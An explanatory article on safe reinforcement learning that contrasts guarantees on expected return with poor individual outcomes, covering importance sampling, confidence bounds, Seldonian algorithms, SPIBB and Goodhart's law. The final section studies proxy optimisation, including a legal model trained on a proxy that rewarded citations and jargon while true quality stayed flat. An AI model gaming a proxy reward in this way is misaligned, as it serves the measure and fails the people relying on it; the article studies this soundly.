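# Expected-Return Guarantees and Poor Individual Outcomes in Safe Reinforcement Learning

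## What a guarantee on expected return promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where a bad action could injure someone, wreck a machine or lose a lot of money. Researchers in this area often prove guarantees about their algorithms. Many of these guarantees are that a new agent will score at least as well as whatever it replaces, on average across all the ways events could unfold. Such a guarantee doesn't limit how badly any single use of the agent can go.

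In *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a guest lecture at Stanford, the computer scientist Philip Thomas compared two policies, or rules an agent uses to choose actions. The first, here called the jackpot policy, returns 10⁹ with a probability of one in a million and otherwise nothing. The second, the steady policy, returns 999 or 1,000 with equal probability. The jackpot policy has a mean return of 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000, and the steady policy has a mean return of 999.5. Brunskill used the same figures in *Lecture 12* (2018) when she taught the Stanford course the following winter.

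Suppose a company uses the steady policy and an algorithm proposes replacing it with the jackpot policy, with a guarantee that the average payment will not fall. The switch satisfies the guarantee because the average rises from 999.5 to 1,000, but the company now gets nothing in 999,999 cases out of a million. This happens without any statistical error or unlucky data.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on who receives the returns and how many times they use the policy. Someone who uses it an enormous number of times and pools the returns should care about the mean, because the average over many independent uses approaches it. But a patient or passenger uses the policy only once or a few times, and even after a million uses there is still a 37% chance that the jackpot policy has never produced the jackpot. It takes about four trillion uses for the standard error of the average to shrink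 to the half-point gap between the two policies.

### The vocabulary

A controller that doses insulin for people with diabetes makes the terms concrete. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the blood glucose level and the size of the coming meal. The *action* is the dose. The *policy* turns the state into an action, and Brunskill's slides give a simple one:

dose = (blood glucose − target glucose) / CF + meal size / CR

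A doctor would normally set the numbers CF and CR, and changing either gives a different policy. Many policies also randomise, choosing action a in state s with probability π(a | s).

After each action the agent receives a *reward*, r, a number that scores how things now stand. A *run* is one use of a fixed policy from start to finish, say one day of dosing; papers also call it an episode or a trajectory. The *return* is what a single run adds up to:

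G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. *Expected return* is the average of the return G over every run the policy could produce, with each run weighted by its probability: J(π) = Σ Pr(run | π) × G(run).

The literature uses these words inconsistently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral dissertation with the same title as the lecture, uses "return" for a single run, as above, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines "return" as the expected sum of rewards. A reader who applies the dissertation's definition to the survey can easily mistake a claim about the average for a claim about every run.

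Returns can vary even when the environment is deterministic. In a test problem from Thomas's dissertation, an agent walks on a four-by-four grid where every move works exactly as intended. One square gives +1 for each step the agent spends there, the exit gives +10, almost all the remaining squares give -1, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The agent would earn the most by staying on the +1 square and leaving at the last moment, but it can't observe how many steps have passed, so the optimal policy is to choose at random whether to stay or leave. Under that policy, the return before rescaling is 7 if the agent leaves the square at once and about 100 if it leaves just in time.

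### Two senses of "true"

The *true reward* measures what people want from the system. Designers can rarely write it down, so they train on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. Each reward function assigns a policy its own expected return, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains, so a policy can rank high on the proxy and low on the true reward. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise it. The same paper reports that this happened quite often across many test problems.

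"True" also means actual rather than estimated. In an online marketing example from Thomas's dissertation, the score is the click-through rate. The existing policy had an observed rate of 0.00432. From 100,000 recorded runs, Thomas estimated a rate of 0.00484 for a new policy and calculated with 95% confidence that its actual rate should exceed 0.00447. He gave the "true" rate, in quotation marks, as 0.004957. That figure describes the policy's actual performance. Whether the advertiser wants clicks, let alone the people who see the adverts, is a question about the reward, and more data on clicks will not settle it.

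A user would like a guarantee on *expected true return*, meaning the policy's actual average return under the true reward. Even with a perfect reward, an estimate can be far from that average. The jackpot policy's actual average is 1,000, but someone who tries it 10,000 times and averages the results will get exactly 0 with 99% probability, and at least 100,000 otherwise.

### Three sources of variation

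Some variation comes from training, because a learning algorithm produces a different policy when it receives different data or starts from a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap.

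Once training is over and the policy is fixed, chance still acts within each run, through noisy sensors, slipping wheels and so on. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about one morning a week, alongside a robot that reliably cooks a plainer one. The two have equal expected returns. Their experiments kept this kind of variation apart from the training kind: ten training runs per algorithm, then 256 runs of each resulting policy. On a simulated four-legged robot with noise in its actions, policies from the popular algorithm SAC typically landed about 119 points from their own median return. Policies from an evolution-strategies method landed less than 1 point away. (This is a comparison of spread only; it leaves open which method had the higher median.)

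Then there is the person or situation that the policy meets. Two patients on the same dosing rule can respond differently day after day, and luck has nothing to do with it. Formal models usually make the patient part of the starting state, which the model draws at random for each run, so expected return averages over patients and over luck in one go. The variance of the return, its average squared distance from the mean, splits cleanly into the three sources. With P for the policy that training produces and Z for the person,

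Var(G) = Var(E[G | P]) + E[Var(E[G | P, Z] | P)] + E[Var(G | P, Z)]

The terms stand for differences between training runs, differences between people, and luck within a run, in that order.

The claim "this insulin controller is safe with 95% confidence" has at least three possible meanings. If the 95% refers to training, and 100 hospitals each train a policy on their own records, about 95 or more should get an acceptable policy, and the others would each put all their patients on a bad one. If it refers to chance within a run, any patient may have dangerously low blood sugar on one day in twenty. At that rate, if days are independent, nearly four in five patients would have at least one such day in a month. If it refers to patients, 95 in 100 are fine every day, and the other five may have dangerously low blood sugar every day.

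Published guarantees of *high-confidence policy improvement*, which promise that a new policy's average is no worse than the old one's, use the training sense. Brunskill writes the condition as

Pr(V of A(D) ≥ V of π_b) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, A(D) is the policy that algorithm A produces from it, π_b is the *baseline policy* already in use, and V is expected return. D is the random quantity, so the *failure probability* δ is the permitted chance that the data lead the algorithm to a policy with lower expected return than π_b, not the chance of a bad outcome on a given day. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas and three co-authors apply the same idea to diabetes. They require the algorithm to have only a small probability of switching to dosing policies that raise the prevalence of hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

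Some guarantees have a separate number for each kind of uncertainty. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), the user sets the confidence parameter δ (0.001 in the experiments), and the paper reports separate ε values that measure the quality of the resulting guarantee. Quoting only δ would make the result sound much stronger than it is.

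### Variance, quantile and CVaR

Expected return is one number taken from a whole distribution. Variance, already defined, describes the spread around it, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the return. The *α-quantile* is the smallest value q such that at least a fraction α of runs return q or less; the median is the 50% quantile. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return within the worst fraction α of runs. Writing q(u) for the u-quantile,

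CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

Authors who work with costs instead of returns put the worst cases at the upper end, so the signs flip.

The jackpot policy's average squared return is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹², and subtracting the squared mean of 10⁶ leaves a variance of about 10¹². Each of the steady policy's returns is half a point from its mean, so its variance is 0.5² = 0.25.

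| Measure | Jackpot policy | Steady policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1,000 | 999.5 |
| Variance | about 10¹² | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | about 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 1% quantile | 0 | 999 |
| Median | 0 | 999 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0 | 999 |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 0 | 999.375 |

Variance is a poor measure of harm because it includes deviations above the mean as well as below it. Adding 1,000 to every return of the jackpot policy leaves its variance at about 10¹², but every run then has a return at least as high as the steady policy's best.

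A quantile has a different limitation because it doesn't measure how bad the returns below it are. Suppose one run in a thousand of the steady policy ended in a loss of a million. The 1% quantile would still be 999, while CVaR for the worst 1% would drop to about −99,100. The main reason to prefer CVaR when rare disasters are a concern is that it reflects how large the losses are. An algorithm can also optimise CVaR directly instead of the mean.

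The choice of α makes little difference to which of these two policies has the higher CVaR. At α = 1 CVaR equals the mean, so the jackpot policy has the higher value, but this happens only once the "worst fraction" includes all but about one run in two billion. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. García and Fernández retell a 1994 example by Heger that compares the mean with this worst case. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ, while the other returns 310 + 2γ both on average and at worst. An agent that maximises the mean gains one point on average and accepts a worst return that is 266 points lower.

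None of these figures shows who gets the bad runs. In the insulin example, 5% of all patient-days are dangerous whether every patient has one bad day in twenty or five patients in a hundred have only bad days. If good and bad days have the same scores in both cases, the pooled mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR are identical. Telling the two cases apart requires computing the measures separately for each patient.

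### What the field means by "safe"

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. Ensuring reasonable performance and respecting safety constraints are rather different ideas.

Thomas's dissertation uses the idea of reasonable performance, calling a method safe if it guarantees with high confidence that every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. Respect for constraints instead requires the agent to stay within a limit, even when exceeding it would bring more reward. Poupart (2025), in *Lecture 10*, gives the example of a self-driving car that minimises arrival time while keeping the probability of a collision at or below a limit β. A policy can meet either standard without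 meeting the other. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the collision limit but performs terribly, and a policy that improves on a reckless baseline can still be reckless.

A policy's return can also vary even when the policy meets a constraint. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) defines the maximum safe-policy return variance as the largest variance in total return among policies that obey a safety limit at every step.

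Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "heavily overloaded" and add two more meanings, alignment with the true objective and acceptance of human intervention, both of which they include in their own definition. They also list several mathematical forms of constraint, some of which limit only an average. An *expected-cost constraint* caps the average cost per run, so it can permit a run with a ruinous cost if enough other runs have low costs. A *chance constraint* caps the probability that a run's cost exceeds a threshold.

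## Improving average performance with statistical confidence

People want to know that a new policy is an improvement before they use it, but all their data come from the old one. For example, a clinic may have years of data on its current dosing rule and none on the rule an algorithm has proposed. The first half of this problem, which Thomas calls *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*, is using recorded runs of one policy to compute a lower bound on the expected return of another. The second half is deciding from that bound whether to replace the old policy.

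### From old records to a new policy

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the recorded runs into two sets.
2. Use the first set to pick one candidate policy.
3. Use the second set to estimate the candidate's expected return, by reweighting the old runs.
4. Subtract a margin of error, which gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. Deploy the candidate if its lower bound is at least as high as the baseline's expected return. Otherwise output "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

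The data is split into two sets because a search through many policies favours those that happened to look good in the data, so testing the chosen policy on the same data would tend to overestimate its performance. The general algorithm in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* also uses the first set to predict whether a candidate will pass the later test, and doubles the margin in that prediction to be cautious. Only one candidate is tested, so it makes sense to choose one that isn't borderline.

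Step 3 relies on *importance sampling*. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, gives the formula for a whole run. Writing π_e for the candidate and π_b for the baseline, each recorded run gets the weight

w = product over all steps of π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

and the estimate is the average of w × G. A run that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline did counts for more, and one it would produce less often counts for less. The probability of a run also depends on how the environment responds to each action, but that part is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio. So the method needs no model of the patient.

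Suppose each run has one decision, a high or a low dose. The baseline chose the high dose 20% of the time, and the candidate would choose it 60%. High-dose runs get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and low-dose runs a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If 200 recorded high-dose runs had an average return of 0.9 and 800 low-dose runs had an average of 0.5, the estimate is (200 × 3 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.74. This equals the average return from choosing doses with the candidate's probabilities, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5.

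This works only if the baseline sometimes took each action the candidate might take. The weights also multiply over a run. With three such decisions a day, a day of high doses has a weight of 27, and with ten it has a weight of 59,049. A few runs then dominate the average. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites a result by Guo and colleagues that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of a run.

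### The margin of error

*Hoeffding's inequality* turns the average of n independent values into a lower bound. If the values lie in a range of width b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true mean ≥ sample mean − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(20) / 2,000), or about 0.039. A candidate with an estimated return of 0.70 then has a lower bound of 0.66, so it passes if the baseline's expected return is 0.65. But if reweighting allows values up to 10, the margin grows to about 0.39 and the lower bound drops to 0.31. Getting the margin back to 0.039 would take 100,000 runs. With weights up to 27, as in the three-meal example, 1,000 runs give a margin greater than 1, the full range of possible returns.

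The full procedure meets the condition for high-confidence policy improvement, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the output policy's expected return is at least the baseline's. If the procedure returns "No Solution Found", the baseline counts as its output. A candidate worse than the baseline can pass only if its lower bound is above its true expected return, which happens with probability at most δ. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user replace J(baseline) with any required level of performance. The argument assumes that the future resembles the past, so the bound may not hold for new patients if they differ from those in the clinic's data.

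δ limits the chance of ending up with a worse policy, but not the fraction of new policies that are worse. Suppose 1,000 clinics each run the algorithm with δ = 0.05, and their baselines are already better than any candidate. The guarantee allows up to about 50 of them to deploy a new policy, and every one of those policies would be worse than the baseline it replaced.

δ also applies to one update. The 2015 paper originally put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds of improvement at 2δ or less. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. At δ = 0.05 that bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. If the rounds were independent the figure would be 64%, but they share training data, and Thomas noted that it remained to be shown whether the lower figure holds.

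### Tighter bounds that are only approximate

Hoeffding's inequality uses nothing about the data except their range, so it has to allow for the most spread-out distribution that fits inside it. Other methods also use the observed spread. Student's t-test subtracts

t × (sample standard deviation) / √n

where t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. There is also an exact bound by Maurer and Pontil that takes the sample variance into account, which Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, use in some of their algorithms. For 1,000 returns between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margins are:

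| Method | Margin at δ = 0.05 | Exact? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 0.039 | Yes |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.017 | Yes |
| Student's t-test | 0.005 | No |

The t-test is approximate because it treats the sample mean as normally distributed. This approximation improves as the sample grows, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution of returns. The *bootstrap* avoids the normality assumption. It draws many new samples from the recorded returns, with replacement, computes the mean of each, and takes a low percentile of those means as the bound. It is still approximate because it treats the recorded returns as the whole distribution.

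Approximate bounds can require far less data than exact ones. In a synthetic regression problem from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 500,000 data points to produce a solution more often than not, while the t-test version needed about 1,500. Over 2,000 trials, the t-test version still violated its constraint in less than a fraction δ of them. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues for approximate bounds in robotics, where exact ones would require far more data than anyone can collect.

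The approximation is least reliable when disasters are rare, so the tail matters even to someone who cares only about the mean. The steady policy with a defect loses a million on one run in a thousand, and its expected return is about −1.5. Of data sets with 1,000 runs, 37% contain no such loss. Every return in these data sets is 999 or 1,000, and the t-test gives a lower bound of about 999.47. The t-test therefore fails at least 37% of the time, although its nominal failure probability is 5%. The bootstrap fails in the same cases because resampling can't produce a loss that isn't in the data. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but the range of returns is about a million wide, so its lower bound is around −38,000. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 1.5 trillion runs.

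*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022) describes a loop that splits the data, trains a policy for one step, tests it with a bootstrapped bound, and repeats until the policy looks ready to deploy. Each extra test increases the chance that a bad policy passes by luck, in addition to any error the bootstrap introduces.

### The Seldonian framework

The procedure so far protects one quantity, the return. Thomas and his co-authors generalised it to any measure of bad behaviour that a user can score from data. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon, if it satisfies

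Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is what algorithm a produces from data D, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values being unacceptable. An algorithm that satisfies the condition only approximately, for example because it uses a t-test, is called *quasi-Seldonian*. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, and researchers have since applied the same kind of test to language models.

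The user doesn't need to know what causes the bad behaviour. In the reinforcement learning version, they only need to score recorded runs, and g is the baseline's expected score minus the new policy's. For example, they can score a run −1 if something unacceptable happened and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the negative of the probability of an unacceptable run, so the guarantee on an average becomes a guarantee that such runs will not become more frequent. With a small change, the user can instead require this probability to stay below a fixed number, regardless of the baseline. This is about as close as the method gets to protecting single runs, since it only limits how often bad runs happen, and only the kinds that the user thought to score.

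On UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website, the researchers explain that they settle for a high probability of avoiding harm because an algorithm that had to be certain it would never cause harm could never act. They also say an algorithm must be able to return "No Solution Found", since a user may ask for something impossible or supply too little data to reach the desired confidence.

### The diabetes simulation

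The main reinforcement learning experiment in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* adjusts two numbers, CR and CF, in the insulin formula. The researchers used one simulated patient, adult#003, in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. They used only one patient because one example is enough to show that the problem and the remedy both exist. Each run simulated one day with three meals of random sizes at random times.

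The baseline drew a random pair of settings each day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15, a range like one a doctor might specify at the start. Part of this range is dangerous because this patient often has hypoglycemia at a CR near 8.5. A CR near 10 is close to optimal. The algorithm could narrow the range to one of 27 smaller ones, each covering a quarter of the original area.

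Importance sampling is very simple in this set-up. Every day whose settings fell inside a candidate's range gets the same weight and every other day drops out, so the basic estimate is an average over roughly a quarter of the days. Six months of data give about 45 days per candidate. (The researchers then reduced the noise with predictions from a second, deliberately inaccurate patient model. The settings that look best in that model would cause frequent hypoglycemia in the real simulation, so it couldn't have chosen the dose by itself.)

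Because there were only 27 candidates, the researchers tested them all on the same data instead of splitting it. Twenty-seven independent tests at the 5% level would accept at least one bad candidate up to 75% of the time. To prevent this, they divided δ = 0.05 by 28, for the 27 candidates and the baseline, so each t-test bound had a nominal failure probability of about 0.0018.

They scored hypoglycemia by severity. A blood glucose reading of x, in mmol/L, earned

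−(x − 6)² / 5 if x is below 6, and 0 otherwise

The constraint required that the expected daily total of this score not get worse. Among the candidates that met it, the algorithm chose the one with the best estimated return on a second reward, which also penalised high readings, but half as heavily. The comparison algorithm used the same 27 candidates, estimates and second reward, and lacked only the safety test.

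The researchers ran 200 trials. The standard algorithm always changed the policy and, according to the paper, "often" chose settings that increased hypoglycemia, even though its reward penalised low readings. This happened mainly with small samples. With about 75 days of data or more, the algorithm made the policy worse in at most about 5% of trials. The Seldonian algorithm never made the policy worse. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data, frequently did with 100 to 150 days, and almost always did by six months. The safety test therefore delayed improvements by one to three months, which is modest given that doctors typically revise these settings every three to six months.

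Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well under the permitted 5%. Without the second patient model, the algorithm sometimes chose worse settings, at a rate the researchers put well below 5%. They also considered whether the doctor's range explained the algorithm's safety, but ruled this out because the standard algorithm had the same range and still did harm.

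All of these percentages refer to the random draw of the data. The guarantee protects an average over days, and this average can improve even as dangerous lows become more common. A reading of 5 mmol/L is normal and carries a penalty of 0.2 points, while a reading of 2, low enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, carries a penalty of 3.2. If the patient has two readings of 5 every day under the baseline and nothing lower, the average penalty is 0.4. A new policy that gives perfect days nine times out of ten and one reading of 2 on the tenth has an average penalty of 0.32. It satisfies the constraint, but the patient now has a medical emergency every ten days where before there were none. Nothing suggests that this happened in the simulation, where low readings of all kinds tend to rise and fall together, but the guarantee doesn't exclude it. If each day were scored −1 for a dangerous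 low and 0 otherwise, the new policy would have failed the constraint, though a dangerous day would still be possible. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) extends the bounds from the mean to the variance.

### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

The methods above accept or reject a whole policy. Laroche and colleagues proposed a finer-grained method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), where "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline, not resampling. The algorithm counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The algorithm can redistribute only the remaining probability.

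Suppose the baseline policy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain too few examples of the first and third. The new policy keeps those two at 0.1 and 0.3 and gives the remaining 0.6 to whichever of the second and fourth actions looks better in the data.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at least J(baseline) − ζ, where

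ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A| × 2^|S| / δ ) ) − estimated gain

V is the largest possible size of a return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in a model built from the data. They describe this as a Bayesian bound, with δ covering uncertainty about the environment given the data. For the importance-sampling bounds, the environment is fixed and the data are random.

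SPIBB handles long runs better because, if V stays fixed, ζ grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ), a rough measure of how far ahead the agent plans. However, the constants in ζ are large. One of the test problems is a five-by-five grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With δ = 0.05 and N = 20, one of the thresholds used in the experiments, the first term of ζ is about 128. The return can't fall by more than 1 in this problem, so a guarantee that it will fall by no more than 128 is worthless. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million.

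The evidence that SPIBB helps at realistic data sizes comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated a data set, trained a policy on it with each algorithm and computed that policy's expected return, repeating this 100,000 times. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with large data sets, because the baseline took some actions very rarely. An action that appeared only once or twice and happened to turn out well looks excellent in the estimated model, so the algorithm builds a policy around it. A competing method called RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, had a very good mean despite some terrible training runs on small data sets. It also worked only with its penalty setting near 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 its policies stayed where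 data were plentiful and did not pursue the goal.

A version of SPIBB for neural networks replaces the counts with a measure of how similar a situation is to those in the data. On a simulated helicopter, ordinary deep learning performed worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of results averaged the lowest score the task allowed. SPIBB with a threshold of 8 or more improved both figures. The theorem covers only problems with a finite number of states, so its guarantee does not apply to this version.

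### How much data the guarantees need

Scholl and colleagues reviewed this family of methods in 2022 and found a mistake in the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB, a variant that allows small departures from the baseline even where data are scarce. The proof assumed that uncertainty grows only slowly from one step to the next. Their counterexample is a state that leads to n others with equal probability. Each of the n appears in the data about 1/n as often as the first state, so the uncertainty about it is about √n times as large. For a discount factor above 0.71, two successor states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues added a condition to the algorithm and proved the new version safe.

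They then tested how much data the valid guarantees require, using a toy problem in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but starts again from the far end if it goes over. The problem has only 25 states and five actions. The optimal policy scores 43.1, choosing actions at random scores 20.7, and the baseline in this test scored 29.5. They set the guarantee to allow a new policy to score at most 8 points below the baseline, or 21.5, which is barely above the random score.

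The original SPIBB could not attain even this weak guarantee in practice. Scholl and colleagues calculate that an action must be tried 1,832,114 times in a state before the algorithm may change anything there. Their formula gives that number at δ = 0.95, but about 2.07 million at the stated δ = 0.05. When they tuned SPIBB only for performance on the same river, the best threshold was 7. The repaired Soft-SPIBB performed best at δ = 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

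The repaired algorithm produced usable results with guarantees switched on. So did DUIPI, which estimates the variance of its value estimates and avoids uncertain actions. The table shows the average score over the worst 1% of training runs.

| Steps of data | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Repaired Soft-SPIBB, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's own lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
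| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Even with 50,000 steps, a lot of data for 25 states, none of the algorithms improves much on 29.5. DUIPI does best with 500,000 steps or more, but its bound is approximate, like a t-test, because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between them. All the bounds held in all 10,000 training runs, although the settings required this in only 99% of them. Scholl and colleagues think this may mean the bounds are too loose, and the gain from switching to Maurer and Pontil's inequality suggests that tighter bounds could recover some of the lost performance.

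When Scholl and colleagues tuned every algorithm for performance, ignoring the guarantees, the ranking depended on the measure. Methods that penalise uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, generally had the best means, while methods that restrict how far the policy may depart from the baseline, such as SPIBB, generally had the best 1%-CVaR, especially with little data. With plentiful data, DUIPI had a better 1%-CVaR than the SPIBB-type methods on one of the two problems. The best SPIBB variant on both measures had no safety proof. Laroche and colleagues also found in 2019 that a relaxed SPIBB without a guarantee beat the proven version in most of their tests. Someone choosing an algorithm for a real system with limited data would have good reason to prefer the unproven versions, even though the field tends to equate safety with proof.

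In both papers, the 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst 1% of 10,000 or 100,000 training runs, where each run's value is the expected return of the policy it produced. It measures how bad a policy an unlucky data set can produce, which matters a great deal to an organisation that will train once and deploy the result. It doesn't measure how badly a single use of the policy can go, because each policy's expected return already averages in the trips over the waterfall. If every data set led an algorithm to the jackpot policy, its 1%-CVaR would be 1,000 over training runs but 0 over single uses of the policy.

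## Protecting average true reward when the measured reward is imperfect

The guarantees in the previous section protect patients only as far as the score reflects what they care about. Other guarantees limit how far expected true return can fall while an algorithm optimises an imperfect proxy. Each relies on an assumption about how the proxy, or the behaviour people already accept, relates to the true reward.

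### Why true return rises and then falls

Suppose a website recommends one of three videos. The proxy is minutes watched, and the true reward is how highly viewers would rate the video afterwards.

| Video | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clickbait | 10 | 4 |
| Documentary | 8 | 10 |
| Broken video | 0 | 0 |

A site that picks at random has an expected proxy return of 6 and an expected true return of 4.67. An algorithm then adjusts the three probabilities to raise the proxy return as fast as possible. At first it mainly moves probability away from the broken video, which also helps viewers. When that video's probability reaches zero, the site recommends clickbait 56% of the time and the documentary 44%, with a proxy return of 9.11 and a true return of 6.67. After that, the algorithm can raise the proxy return only by replacing the documentary with clickbait. It ends up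 recommending clickbait every time, which raises the proxy return to 10 but lowers the true return to 4, below that of choosing at random.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and five co-authors checked how often this happens in small artificial problems. They used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, sets of up to 512 states with random transitions, and branching trees. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing intensity, producing policies that ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal for that proxy.

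The true return ended below its peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points. This percentage includes small drops and depends on how the researchers sampled the problems, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. True reward also does not always rise at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

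### Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure

A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at step t), summed over all steps t

Expected return adds up the discounted average reward at each step. Grouping the same terms by state and action instead of by step gives

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a), summed over all states and actions

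So expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The video site makes only one decision per run, so its occupancy measure is the three probabilities. The true return of the 56/44 mixture is 0.556 × 4 + 0.444 × 10 = 6.67.

The possible occupancy measures form a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. For the video site, the shape is a triangle. Each reward function has a direction in which its expected return rises fastest. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90° apart, a step along the proxy direction raises both returns. Eventually the path hits a side, for example when a probability reaches zero, and has to follow it. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true one, the true return falls. On the video site, the two reward directions are 47° apart, but the move from documentary to clickbait is at 127° to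 the true one.

A small angle between the measured and true rewards doesn't guarantee a small loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: a common state with reward 0, an unpleasant intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 20. The agent has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and then returns to the common state and waits. If each wait lasts about 100 steps, repeatedly going for the goal earns about 0.2 per step.

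Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state +1 because people associate it with progress. The angle between the proxy and the true reward function is only about 5°, but an agent that stays in that state forever earns 1 per step under the proxy and −1 under the true reward, the worst possible average.

### The early-stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes stopping optimisation before the true return can start to fall. The designer assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the next step from one occupancy measure to another is at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy return rises by ‖R₁‖ × cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies.

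A true reward within θ of the proxy can be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the step, and its return falls if that angle exceeds 90°. This becomes possible once φ exceeds 90° − θ, or equivalently once cos φ is less than sin θ. The algorithm therefore stops before the first step for which

(rise in proxy return) / (distance between occupancy measures) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

With θ = 30°, this means stopping as soon as the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate.

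On the video site, ‖R₁‖ is about 7.48. A designer who allows for an angle of up to 50° gets a threshold of 5.7. While the algorithm phases out the broken video, the proxy rises by 7.48 per unit of distance. Replacing the documentary with clickbait would raise it by only 1.41 per unit, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm stops at the 56/44 mixture, where the true return peaks at 6.67.

The theorem behind the rule shows that no step before the stopping point lowers expected true return, whichever reward function within θ is the true one, so the final policy is at least as good on average as the starting policy. This is a weak guarantee in the paper's version, which starts from a policy that acts at random. But the theorem applies to any two policies, so the same check would work starting from a baseline already in use.

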